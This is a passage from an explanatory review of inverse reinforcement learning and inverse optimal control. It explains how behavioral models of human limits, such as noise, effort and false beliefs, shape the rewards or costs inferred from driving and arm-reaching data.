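# Inferring what people want from their behavior with explicit models of human limitations

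## The problem: behavior shows both what people want and what limits them

Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control are two families of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. Both start from recorded behavior, such as a driver's routes or the path of a reaching hand, and search for rewards or costs that would explain it. Engineers, economists, movement scientists and AI researchers use them.

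People's behavior depends on their limits as well as on what they want. Their hands are unsteady, their information is incomplete, they plan only a few steps ahead, and they dislike effort. A commuter who walks past a good café every morning may dislike the coffee or may never have noticed the café, and the walk looks the same in both cases. The observer, meaning the scientist or AI system doing the inferring, therefore has to assume something about the person's limits to infer what the person wants. If that assumption is wrong, the inference may be wrong too.

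### From wants to behavior and back

Researchers usually frame the problem as a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of acting over time. At each moment the world is in some state, such as the commuter standing at a particular street corner. The commuter picks an action, such as turning left, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities are called transitions. A reward function R represents what the person wants by giving a number to each state and action. Movement scientists tend to use a cost function instead, which is the reward function with its sign reversed. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received three steps from now has a present value of 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3.

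A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the person picks an action in each state. Finding a good policy is easier if we know the value of each action, written Q\*(s, a). This is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward expected afterwards if the person acts as well as possible from the next step on. The forward problem is to find the best policy for a given reward function. The observer faces the inverse problem of inferring the reward function, using only demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

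What joins the two is a behavioral model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Everything the observer believes about the person's limits goes in here. Given a behavioral model M, the observer can calculate the likelihood of a reward function, which is the probability that a person with those wants and those limits would have produced the demonstration D. Bayes' rule then turns the calculation round:

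$$P(R \mid D, M) \;\propto\; P(R) \times P(D \mid R, M)$$

The left side is the posterior, the plausibility of R after watching. P(R) is the prior, its plausibility before. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in this form. They assumed that the person's policy stays the same throughout the record, which lets the observer multiply the probabilities of the single steps:

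$$P(D \mid R, M) = \prod_i \pi_M(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

where the factor for step i is the probability, under M, that a person with reward function R takes action a_i in state s_i. (Someone who is still learning the task breaks this assumption.) The prior can carry real knowledge. In many practical problems most states hardly matter, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that keeps most rewards near zero. For a task with a goal they suggest one that lets a few states carry high rewards.

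They use a small example with four states to show why they infer a whole distribution over rewards, where earlier methods returned a single answer. The policy keeps steering the agent back to one state, from which it sometimes moves by chance to either of two others. A high reward at any of these three states would explain the policy, so the posterior includes all three explanations and gives each a weight. However, the posterior takes M as given, since M appears on both sides of the formula, so it is only as good as the observer's reasons for accepting M.

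### Two traditions

The older tradition began with machines, when Kalman (1964) took a control law, which is an engineer's policy, and asked for all the costs that would make it optimal. The full answer covered linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic cost. Within that class, a stable control law is optimal for some cost exactly when the return difference, a standard measure of what feedback does to disturbances, has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Two points from this work have lasted. Many costs may make the same control law optimal, which is why Kalman asked for all of them. Some control laws are also optimal for no cost in the class, so observing behavior can sometimes rule out every cost in it.

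Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace a line of research from Kalman to studies of human movement by Mombaur and colleagues in 2010 and Berret and colleagues in 2011. Those studies use a nested loop, in which the computer proposes a cost function, solves the entire control problem for it, compares the resulting movement with the recorded one, then adjusts the cost function and repeats. Solving the control problem repeatedly is slow and becomes infeasible for movements with many variables.

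The machine-learning tradition goes back to 1998, when Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for this problem. They wanted to teach machines by example and to find out what reward a natural system maximizes. As in Kalman's problem, many reward functions made the observed policy optimal. To choose among them, they used a rule of thumb and preferred the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

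The two terms now overlap so much that the *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* lists inverse optimal control as a synonym in its entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Economists had developed much the same methods in the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the equations are the same under common assumptions.

### When a good fit is enough

Much of this work has not needed the true reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm finds a policy nearly as good as the expert's, judged by the expert's reward function, even if it never recovers that function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and time spent in the wrong lane, a policy that matches the expert's discounted total for each feature earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. Route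 recommendation has had similar practical success. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a model of travelers' preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Alignment researchers ask for more, because they want AI systems to pursue what people actually want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the alignment problem as a game between a person and a robot. The person's reward function scores both players, and the robot has to learn it. A robot that only copied the person would also copy their mistakes, and would have no guidance in situations the person never demonstrated. A robot that pursues an inferred reward function can act in new situations, perhaps more skillfully than the person. But any error in that function, which would be harmless if the robot were only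 copying, then affects its actions. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its rewards from city traffic. If the inferred rewards mix what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city and fail on country roads.

A good fit cannot rule this out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not fully determine the reward function.

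### The three standard behavioral models

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three behavioral models as the most common in the field.

Ng and Russell assumed optimality, meaning that the person always takes an action with the highest value. This assumption is brittle because a single mistake counts as proof that the mistaken action was at least as good as every other available action.

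Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the person's choices approach optimal ones. Notation varies between papers. Ramachandran and Amir call this parameter α, Rawat and Rust use its inverse and keep β for the discount factor, and Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although a higher β means less randomness.

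The third model, maximum causal entropy, treats the person as maximizing discounted reward plus a weight α times the entropy of each choice along the way. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is zero when the choice is certain and ln 2, about 0.69, when two options are equally likely. The model grew out of a method that Ziebart and colleagues (2008) developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for driving records, which are noisy and imperfect. That first version also counted randomness in the environment as entropy, which made the modeled person too fond of risk. A 2010 correction, which added the word "causal", counts only the randomness in the person's own choices.

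For a single choice with no later choices, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy give the same probabilities, with α = 1/β. They differ over sequences of choices. Suppose two streets lead home, one directly and one by way of a fork into two lanes, and all three routes are equally good. Under noisy rationality, the streets have equal value, so the person takes each street half the time and each lane a quarter of the time. Maximum causal entropy adds the entropy of the later choice to the value of the forking street, so the person takes each of the three routes a third of the time. Rawat and Rust consider the first pattern a bias of noisy rationality, because routes with fewer branches gain probability without offering more reward. Neither pattern obviously matches how people choose routes.

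### Four choices out of five

The smallest useful example has one person and two options. The person picks A over B 80% of the time. Under noisy rationality, dividing one choice probability by the other makes the sum in the formula cancel, which leaves

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta \,(Q_A - Q_B) = \ln \frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The behavior determines only the product of β and the value difference. A person with β = 1 who values A by 1.39 more than B would make these choices, and so would a person with β = 2 who values A by 0.69 more. The first person cares more and chooses less carefully, but we cannot tell the two apart however many choices between A and B we observe.

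Often this does not matter, because A comes out ahead in both cases, but it does when the observer has to weigh one preference against another. Suppose the same person also picks C over D 80% of the time, but makes that choice late at night, when β has dropped from 2 to 1. An observer who assumes the same β for both choices will conclude that the two preferences are equally strong, when the second is actually twice as strong.

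The other assumptions do worse on the same data. An observer who assumes the person is optimal must conclude that someone who sometimes takes A and sometimes B values them equally, even if that person chose A four times out of five. A reward of zero for everything makes this behavior optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* says that a useful reward function has to distinguish desired policies from undesired ones, which a zero reward cannot do. At the other extreme, an observer who sets β to zero expects A and B to be equally likely whatever the person wants. All reward functions then have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior.

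The formula also doesn't explain why the person chooses B 20% of the time. Ramachandran and Amir treat these choices as failures to pick the better option. In the economists' version, the person never errs, and B was the better choice on those occasions because of something the observer cannot see, such as a mood or a passing need. Under maximum causal entropy, the person benefits from the mixing itself. All three interpretations give the same 80% for A, but they have different implications for how to help. An assistant that always fetches A does the person a favor if the choices of B were mistakes, but is wrong one time in five if the person had unseen reasons for them.

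### Random and systematic error

An observer can reduce the effect of this kind of random error by watching more choices. After 100 choices, sampling error typically puts the estimate of β times the value difference between about 1.15 and 1.66. After 10,000 choices, the range shrinks to between 1.36 and 1.41. This works if the behavioral model includes the right kind of randomness. That condition matters for movement, where noise grows with the strength of the motor command and people plan around that noise.

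Systematic error biases choices in the same direction every time. Suppose A and B are cafés, β is 1, and the person would be 1 unit better off at B. The person wrongly believes that B has a long queue, and the imagined wait lowers B's value by 2.39 units. A then looks better by 1.39 units, and the person goes there 80% of the time. An observer who assumes the person's beliefs are correct infers a preference for A. Watching for more mornings makes the observer more confident that the person is 1.39 units better off at A, when the person is actually 1 unit worse off there.

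In their plain-language account, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate say that all three standard models in effect assume noisily optimal behavior. These models allow for random mistakes but not for a false belief about a queue, so the effect of the belief ends up in the inferred reward function. Such a mismatch between the behavioral model and how the person acts is called misspecification.

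One response is to include the person's beliefs in the model. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) does this by assuming that people act optimally given their own internal picture of the task, which may differ from the real task. The observer in the café example would then need evidence that separates a taste for A from a mistake about B. This is hard to do, and research on it is fairly new. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring rewards from the behavior of people with bounded rationality, or on telling an inability to optimize from a false belief.

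The following sections go through an observer's steps in order. The observer lists what the person might be minimizing, models the person's limits, works out what can be inferred from the data, and fits the model. The observer then checks how much damage a wrong model does and, finally, tests the inferred goals on real people.

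## Listing what the person may be minimizing: error, effort and smoothness

Before inferring a cost function, the observer has to decide what could be in it. Movement scientists usually write the total cost as a weighted sum,

$$C = w_1 C_1 + w_2 C_2 + \dots + w_n C_n$$

where each $C_i$ is a candidate cost, such as energy use or final error, and the weight $w_i$ says how much it counts. The observer chooses the candidates, and the recorded movements determine the weights. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them leaves the best movement unchanged. A cost that the observer left off the list cannot get a weight. If it affects the movement, the fit will credit its effect to whichever listed costs resemble it.

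### The usual candidates

In the table, x is the position of the hand, θ the joint angles, τ the torques (turning forces) at the joints, T the duration and g the goal.

| Cost | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Hand jerk | $\int_0^T \lVert \dddot{x} \rVert^2 dt$ | how abruptly the hand's acceleration changes |
| Torque change | $\frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \sum_i \dot{\tau}_i^2 \, dt$ | how abruptly the torques change |
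| Mechanical energy | $\int_0^T \lvert \dot{\theta}^{\top} \tau \rvert \, dt$ | the work done at the joints |
| Time | $T$ | how long the movement lasts |
| Final error | $(x(T) - g)^2$ | the squared distance from the goal at the end |

Flash and Hogan proposed the jerk cost in 1985. For a reach of length A it has an exact solution, which *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* gives as

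$$x(t) = A\,(10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5), \qquad s = t/T$$

Minimizing hand jerk always produces a straight path between two points, with a speed that rises and falls symmetrically and peaks halfway through at 1.875 times the average. Many human reaches look much like this, but some are curved. Unlike hand jerk, the torque-change cost that Uno and colleagues proposed in 1989 depends on the arm's mass and inertia. Katayama (2025), in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, notes that minimizing torque change can reproduce curved reaches and reaches with a spring attached to the hand.

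Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, simulated an arm that minimizes only mechanical energy. Its hand paths curved strongly, and from two of the five starting postures it moved only one of its two joints.

Time belongs on the list because smoothness alone always favors slower movements. Substituting the solution above into the jerk formula gives a total penalty of 720A²/T⁵. Doubling the duration cuts this to 1/32, and increasing it further always lowers the penalty more, so no duration is best. Adding a penalty for time fixes this. It also changes the shape of the movement. In *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement*, Assila, Braithwaite and colleagues (2026) made penalties count more the later they occurred, and the simulated speed then peaked early, as it does in real fast movements. They compared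 their simulations with 29 fast arm extensions by one participant. A mixture of jerk, energy and time matched the recorded wrist speeds better than jerk alone. When the penalties were based on joint angles, however, jerk and time without energy did worse than jerk alone.

Squaring the final error is a convention that may not match how people feel about missing. Körding and Wolpert tested this in *The loss function of sensorimotor learning* (2004) by controlling how lopsided people's errors were. Suppose that 80% of your shots land 1 cm left of where you aim and 20% land 4 cm to the right. To minimize squared error, you should aim straight at the target, because the errors then average zero. To minimize plain distance, you should aim 1 cm to the right, so that 80% of your shots hit the target and the rest miss by 5 cm. Where people aim therefore shows how much they mind large errors. Körding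 and Wolpert found that the cost grew roughly with the square of the error when errors were small, and clearly more slowly when they were large. Squared error is therefore a good approximation but penalizes large errors too heavily, a point that *Interference and Shaping in Sensorimotor Adaptations with Rewards* repeats. Assuming squared error can also lead an observer to infer the wrong goal. If someone aimed 1 cm to the right of the target to minimize plain distance, the observer would conclude that the target was 1 cm further right than it was.

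### Why several costs fit the same reach

For reaches between two points on a horizontal surface, minimizing hand jerk, torque change or the scatter of the end point gives a nearly straight path with a bell-shaped speed profile. Berret and colleagues point out that people vary so much from one reach to the next, and arm models simplify so much, that all of these predictions count as acceptable. The task also limits how much the predictions can differ, because it fixes where the hand starts and stops.

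People may also be minimizing several things at once. When a pointing task demands more accuracy in the same time, people tense opposing muscles, which uses more energy. When they are tired, they balance accuracy and energy differently. These findings make a mixture plausible, but a theory that allows any mixture for any task is harder to test because it could explain almost anything. Berret and colleagues acknowledge this problem and addressed it by finding a task in which minimizing each candidate quantity predicts a different movement.

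### Two ways to recover the weights

A one-step example shows how both methods work. A person moves a hand from 0 to x. The person wants to end near a goal g but dislikes effort, which grows with the square of the distance, so the cost is

$$q(x-g)^2 + r x^2$$

Suppose the observer knows the goal is at 10 cm and sees the hand stop at 8 cm. What is r/q, the weight of effort relative to error?

The two-level method, the nested loop of the early movement studies, tries a set of weights, solves for the best movement, compares it with the recorded one, adjusts the weights and repeats. With r/q = 0, the best movement is 10 cm, too far. With r/q = 0.5, it is 6.7 cm, too short. The search settles on 0.25, which gives exactly the recorded 8 cm. For a real arm, Berret and colleagues needed up to a few minutes for each set of weights, and solved about 10,000 control problems for 20 people. The search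 can also stop at a local minimum, where no small change in the weights improves the match, even though very different weights would fit better.

The faster method never simulates a movement. It relies on the fact that at a minimum, a tiny change in the movement makes no difference to the cost, so the derivative is zero:

$$2q(x-g) + 2rx = 0$$

With x = 8 and g = 10, this becomes −4q + 16r = 0, so r/q = 0.25. For an arm, the corresponding equations (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions) also contain an unknown multiplier for each constraint, such as the laws of motion. Once the observer substitutes the recorded movement, the equations are linear in the weights and multipliers, so a computer can solve them almost instantly by least squares.

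### Reaching for a bar

Berret and colleagues had 20 people sit in front of a vertical bar 2.5 meters tall. The participants looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip at any height they chose. Each person made 20 reaches from each of five starting postures. All but two participants were consistent, and the height they chose depended on the starting posture.

The eight candidates were hand jerk, joint jerk, joint acceleration, torque, torque change, mechanical energy, the size of the motor command, and a "geodesic" measure of path length that accounts for the arm's inertia. Berret and colleagues modeled the arm as two rigid segments and ran the two-level method on each person's average reaches, using one set of weights for all five postures.

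On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost, and joint smoothness (acceleration and jerk together) about 35%. Torque change and the size of the motor command contributed almost nothing. These shares can look very different from the weights because the costs have different units. Energy typically had ten times the weight of joint acceleration. A mixture of energy and smoothness clearly fitted 15 of the 20 people. Energy got no weight for two people, the same two who touched the bar at widely scattered points. That is encouraging, since moving up and down the bar wastes energy.

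Berret and colleagues then fixed the ratio at ten to one for everybody and compared this mixture with each single cost. Smoothness alone predicted the height of the touch best, with an average error of about 5 cm, against 8 cm for the mixture, 11 cm for energy and 23 cm for the motor command. The mixture predicted the shape of the path best. From two of the postures, smoothness alone predicted a path that curved the wrong way, and energy alone predicted one that curved too much. The comparison favored the mixture, because its ratio came from the same reaches it was predicting. The height of the touch is also weak evidence about costs, because from each posture, touching anywhere along a stretch of the bar had a cost within 10% of the minimum.

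### When the weights can be trusted

The main weakness of the optimality-condition method is its sensitivity to noise. Suppose the person in the one-step example always stops at 8 cm, but a poor sensor reads 6 cm half the time and 10 cm the other half. The two-level method picks the ratio whose predicted movement is closest to the readings, which is still 0.25. The optimality-condition method, with q fixed at 1, picks the ratio that comes closest to satisfying the equation across all the readings, which is 0.18. More readings of this kind won't help, because the equation multiplies each noisy reading by the weight being fitted, so a smaller weight makes the errors look smaller.

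Statisticians have proved that this flaw is general. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, cite earlier work in which noise of 0.1 degrees in the joint angles produced large errors in the weights. Human recordings are much noisier. *3DIOC* (2024), which studies linear systems, says that the two-level method is the one to use when observations are noisy, and that its predictions are guaranteed to approach the best achievable ones as data accumulate. Noise causes another problem when a movement reaches a limit, such as the end of a joint's range. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) points out that a noisy recording has no chance of showing the joint exactly at its limit, so the equations treat the limit as if it had no effect. The method still does well when the noise is small enough.

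*Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (2018) showed that methods based on optimality conditions can infer the wrong weights from a recording of only part of a movement, because the best way to start a movement depends on what comes later.

Newer methods are designed to be both fast and resistant to noise. The single-level method of Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet adjusts the weights and a simulated movement at the same time. The simulated movement has to satisfy the optimality conditions while staying as close as possible to the recording, so the recording itself no longer has to be optimal. In simulations of a two-joint arm, the single-level method took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 seconds for the two-level method, and recovered the movement well even with heavy noise.

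Recovering the weights was harder. At some noise levels, the method reproduced the movement accurately but got the weights wrong. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to costs that favor nearly the same movements, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Exchanging one for the other hardly changes the best movement, so a little noise can change which one the method gives more weight. This is harmless when predicting where a hand will go, but it is a serious problem when inferring what the person cares about, and a faster algorithm will not solve it.

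Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach*, tested a faster version of the two-level method on five real reaches by one participant in the bar experiment. Their version calculates how the best movement shifts as the weights change, which the older version estimates by trial. The new version took 27 seconds on average and the old one 100, with similar accuracy for four of the five starting postures. For one of those four, the two versions gave quite different weights, which suggests that there are several local minima.

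An observer can also check the list of costs before trusting the weights. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) measures the distance from the recorded movement to the nearest movement that would be optimal under some mixture of the listed costs. If this distance is large, the list cannot explain the movement. The paper also calculates a lower bound on the distance. Without that bound, a poor fit might only mean that the search missed a closer movement. The bounds apply to simple quadratic costs, and a list that passes the test may still be the wrong one.

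### Weights that change during a movement

The weights so far have stayed the same throughout each movement, but a person may care about speed early in a reach and about accuracy near the end. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) splits the reaches from the bar experiment into segments and gives each segment its own weights. It uses a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a movement becomes exponentially less likely as the weighted total being minimized rises. With one set of weights, the predicted joint angles were off by 10.4 degrees on average. Six segments reduced this error to 6.4 degrees, and eight reduced it to 5.6. On reaches not used for fitting, including those of a second person, the error was about 8 degrees.

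The same group extended the work to 15 people in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), looking for a single cost function, with changing weights, that would cover every person and starting posture. The paper reports an error 27% lower than with Berret's constant weights, but that seems too high. Its figures for the five postures average 12.5 degrees for the shared function and 15.7 for Berret's weights, an improvement of 20%. The overall figure behind the 27% is identical to the result for a single posture elsewhere in the paper, so it looks like a copying error.

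A 20% improvement is still notable for a function that uses the same weights for everyone. Giving each person their own weights barely lowered the error. But the comparison favors the new method, because Berret and colleagues chose their weights to match the fingertip's path, while the 2026 paper measures error in joint angles. The new method's weights can also change every two samples. With seven costs, that is 3.5 weights per sample, for only two joint angles and two joint velocities. Weights this flexible can fit errors in the arm model as easily as changes in what the person wants. This is less of a risk for the shared function, because the same weights had to fit 75 reaches.

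The two groups disagree about what people minimize. In the 2026 analysis, joint acceleration dominates, especially at the start and end of the reach, torque change matters somewhat in the middle, and energy has little influence. Mehrdad and colleagues argue that Berret's weights fit too poorly to support any conclusion about energy, because many mixtures would fit equally badly. Dahmani and colleagues included the hand's distance from the bar throughout the movement in their list, and found that it dominated for four of the five postures. Three analyses of recordings from the same experiment thus ranked three different costs first. This disagreement is a reason not to read such weights yet as a description of what people care about, but it does not show which analysis is right, because the lists, the fitting methods and the measures of error all differed.

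### Is effort a want or a limit?

In the one-step example, the observer knew the goal. Usually the goal is what the observer is trying to find out. Solving the equation for x gives

$$x = \frac{g}{1 + r/q}$$

A person who reaches 8 cm could have a goal at 8 cm and no effort cost, a goal at 10 cm with r/q = 0.25, or a goal at 12 cm with r/q = 0.5, where r/q is the weight on effort relative to error. An observer who leaves effort off the list will conclude that the goal is at 8 cm in all three cases.

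*Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* describes a laboratory task in which people had to bring a cursor as close as possible to a target after the experimenters had displaced the cursor. Final error alone did not account for their behavior, so the model also needed a penalty for moving the cursor away from where it already was, possibly because an unplanned correction takes effort.

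An observer who gets r/q right still has to decide whether effort is part of what the person wants, since people like to spare themselves, or an obstacle between the person and the goal, which the observer should subtract. People use more energy when a task demands accuracy, so they seem to trade effort against accuracy rather than treat it as a strict limit, such as an arm that is too short. Berret and colleagues suggest that saving energy guards against fatigue and moving smoothly guards against injury, and most people would say they want to avoid both. But someone who makes this trade isn't necessarily glad to have stopped short of the goal.

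For the person with a goal of 10, with q = 1 and r = 0.25, stopping at 8 gives a penalty of 4 for error and 16 for effort, a total of 20. Reaching 10 gives a penalty of 25, all for effort. An assistant that can only encourage the person to reach further should leave them alone if effort is something they want to avoid, and urge them on if it is only an obstacle. A physiotherapist may be right to urge on a patient who has asked to regain the use of an arm, but most people putting away groceries would find it annoying.

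If a robot does the moving, the person's effort drops to zero, and the robot should go to 10 on either view. It would stop at 8 only if it copied the whole cost function and applied the effort term to its own motors, so the effort term has to refer to the person's muscles. Oguz, Zhou and Wollherr (2018) use it this way in *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions*, where they suggest that a robot could plan its own movements so that its human partner can move more efficiently. But if the person's goal was 8 all along, the robot would overshoot by 2 cm.

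Smoothness is a harder case because few people care about jerk for its own sake. Harris and Wolpert showed in 1998 that reaches can be smooth because people are trying to land accurately and stronger motor commands are less precise, an effect called signal-dependent noise. If that is the reason, the weight on smoothness reflects unsteady muscles, and a robot with steadier motors has no reason to copy it.

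## Modeling noise in muscles and senses

Unsteady muscles can make a person's movements smooth, and can also lead the person to stop short of a target. Stopping short looks just like a dislike of effort, so the observer needs a model of the errors in the person's muscles and senses to tell the two causes apart.

### Stopping short without minding the effort

Suppose a person wants to move a hand to a goal g and doesn't mind effort at all, but has unsteady muscles. A command u brings the hand to

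$$x = u(1 + k\varepsilon)$$

where ε is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average the hand goes as far as the person intended, with a standard deviation of ku, so doubling the command doubles the typical error. The person wants the smallest expected squared distance from the goal:

$$E[(x-g)^2] = (u-g)^2 + k^2u^2$$

Here $(u-g)^2$ is the penalty for aiming away from the goal and $k^2u^2$ is the penalty for noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best aim:

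$$u = \frac{g}{1+k^2}$$

With k = 0.5 and a goal at 10 cm, the person should aim at 8 cm. Aiming short adds 4 to the expected squared error but reduces the part caused by noise from 25 to 16.

An observer who ignores the noise sees reaches that average 8 cm, applies the effort formula from the previous section, and gets r/q = 0.25, even though the person has no such dislike of effort. The mistake is easy to make because the noise penalty, like an effort penalty, grows with the square of the command.

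The spread of repeated reaches can settle the matter. This person's reaches have a standard deviation of 4 cm, while someone with steady muscles and r/q = 0.25 would stop at 8 cm every time. Someone with both noisy muscles and an effort cost on the command would aim at

$$u = \frac{g}{1 + r/q + k^2}$$

The observer can calculate the sum r/q + k² from the average reach, and here it is 0.25. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives k. With a standard deviation of 4 cm, k is 0.5, so noise accounts for the whole 0.25. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, k would be 0.25 and k² about 0.06, leaving about 0.19 for effort.

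Reaches to a single target are not quite enough, though. A tremor whose standard deviation is 4 cm whatever the command adds the same amount to the expected error wherever the person aims, so it gives them no reason to aim short. A person with this tremor and r/q = 0.25 would also average 8 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm. If the observer moves the goal to 5 cm, both people will average 4 cm, but the spread will shrink to 2 cm for the person whose noise depends on the command and stay at 4 cm for the person with the tremor. The observer also has to know where the goal is. Without that, they can still infer k from the spread, but they can't tell a distant goal with a high effort cost from a nearer goal with a low one.

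Removing the noise would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the person controls a robot arm that filters out the shaking. If they stopped short because of noise, they will now go all the way to 10 cm. If they stopped short because of effort, and the robot arm takes just as much effort to control, they will still stop at 8 cm.

### Noise that grows with the signal

The assumption that error grows with the command has good support. Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, notes that a moving arm can miss its target, even though an arm resting on a table doesn't bounce around. When people press against a fixed object in the laboratory, the standard deviation of their muscle force rises linearly with the average force. The causes of this signal-dependent noise are not entirely clear, but random firing of nerve cells and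 the order in which the body recruits the nerve cells that drive a muscle explain at least part of it.

The senses behave similarly in that uncertainty about a quantity grows in proportion to the quantity, which is known as Weber's law. In vision, the relevant quantity is the distance between an object and the point the person is looking at. If the person's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm for an object 10 cm from that point, it will be about 1 cm for an object 20 cm away. Looking for longer reduces the error at first, but it soon levels off at a value that is also proportional to the distance. Todorov accounts for this by adding noise to the person's internal estimate as well as to the signals from the eyes.

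Harris and Wolpert explain smooth movement by noise in the muscles. Abrupt changes of speed take strong commands, and stronger commands produce more noise. Suppose the hand has to move 10 cm, and the noise has a standard deviation of k = 0.5 times the command. A single command of 10 gives a standard deviation of 5 cm. Two commands of 5 with independent noise give a variance of 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5, or a standard deviation of about 3.5 cm. Spreading the movement over time therefore makes it smoother and more accurate.

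This also explains why people are less accurate when they hurry. Todorov simulated 10 cm reaches lasting between 0.25 and 0.35 seconds. With command-dependent noise, the slower reaches ended closer together, as they do in people. With noise of a fixed size, set to the same average level, the slower reaches ended further apart because the noise had more time to build up.

In the same simulations, an effort penalty and command-dependent noise both made the hand stop short, but the effort penalty had a much stronger effect. This is probably because the simulated person sent a new command every 10 milliseconds and could correct earlier errors, so much of the noise averaged out. The single-command example therefore exaggerates how much noise alone would make a real reach fall short. Later tests showed that leaving the noise out can still badly distort the inferred costs.

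### Correcting a movement on the way

In Harris and Wolpert's model, a person plans the whole movement in advance, but real people watch and feel their hands as they move and make corrections. Todorov and Jordan's *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) models these corrections. At each moment, the person estimates the state of the hand and picks the command with the lowest expected cost from there on. The person has learned a rule for responding to errors and doesn't plan a single path from start to finish.

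In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan show that the best strategy under uncertainty is to correct only those deviations that interfere with the task. For example, suppose you are reaching for a vertical bar that you may touch at any height. If your hand drifts 3 cm upward, moving it back takes effort and adds noise, and doesn't help you touch the bar. If your hand is 3 cm too far from the bar, you have to correct it or you will miss. Your reaches will therefore vary widely in height and much less in depth.

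An observer can therefore use scatter as evidence of what a person wants. If a person lets their hand wander in some direction and never corrects it, they probably don't care about that direction. Or they may be unable to see or feel the error, which is one reason to model the senses. Scatter may also help separate noise from effort. Todorov reports that the difference in scatter between corrected and uncorrected directions depends on the command-dependent noise, and that raising the effort penalty while holding this noise constant reduces the difference.

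In the simulations of *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (2026), when the senses were very noisy or slow, the best strategy was to tense opposing muscles, which steadies the arm without feedback, and to make fewer corrections. Tensing the muscles uses extra energy, so an observer who assumes that the person has good senses might conclude that they hardly mind effort, when they are making up for poor feedback.

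Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Embodied sensorimotor control* that optimal control models can reproduce observed movements but cannot predict how the neurons in each brain region contribute to them. This limitation matters less to an observer who only wants to infer costs, since that requires a good description of the behavior, not of the brain.

### Why estimation and control depend on each other

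Optimal feedback control is hard to calculate in general. Researchers therefore often use a linear model, in which the effects of states and commands simply add up. Todorov and Jordan included command-dependent noise in theirs but kept the sensory noise at a fixed size. Todorov's 2005 version lets both kinds of noise grow:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \xi_t + \sum_i \varepsilon^i_t\, C_i u_t$$

$$y_t = H x_t + \omega_t + \sum_i \delta^i_t\, D_i x_t$$

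The state x lists everything relevant about the body and the task, such as the hand's position, its velocity and the location of the target. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the command u changes it. The person observes x only through a signal y, and H determines which parts of the state they can sense. The terms ξ and ω are noise of a fixed size. The two sums are the signal-dependent noise, where ε and δ are random numbers. The matrices C set how fast motor noise grows with the command, and the matrices D set how fast sensory noise grows with the state, as in Weber's law.

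The person minimizes an expected quadratic cost,

$$E\left[\sum_t \left(x_t^{\top} Q_t\, x_t + u_t^{\top} R\, u_t\right)\right]$$

where Q contains the weights on errors in the task and R the weights on effort. Their behavior then has two parts, a filter that estimates the state and a controller that acts on the estimate:

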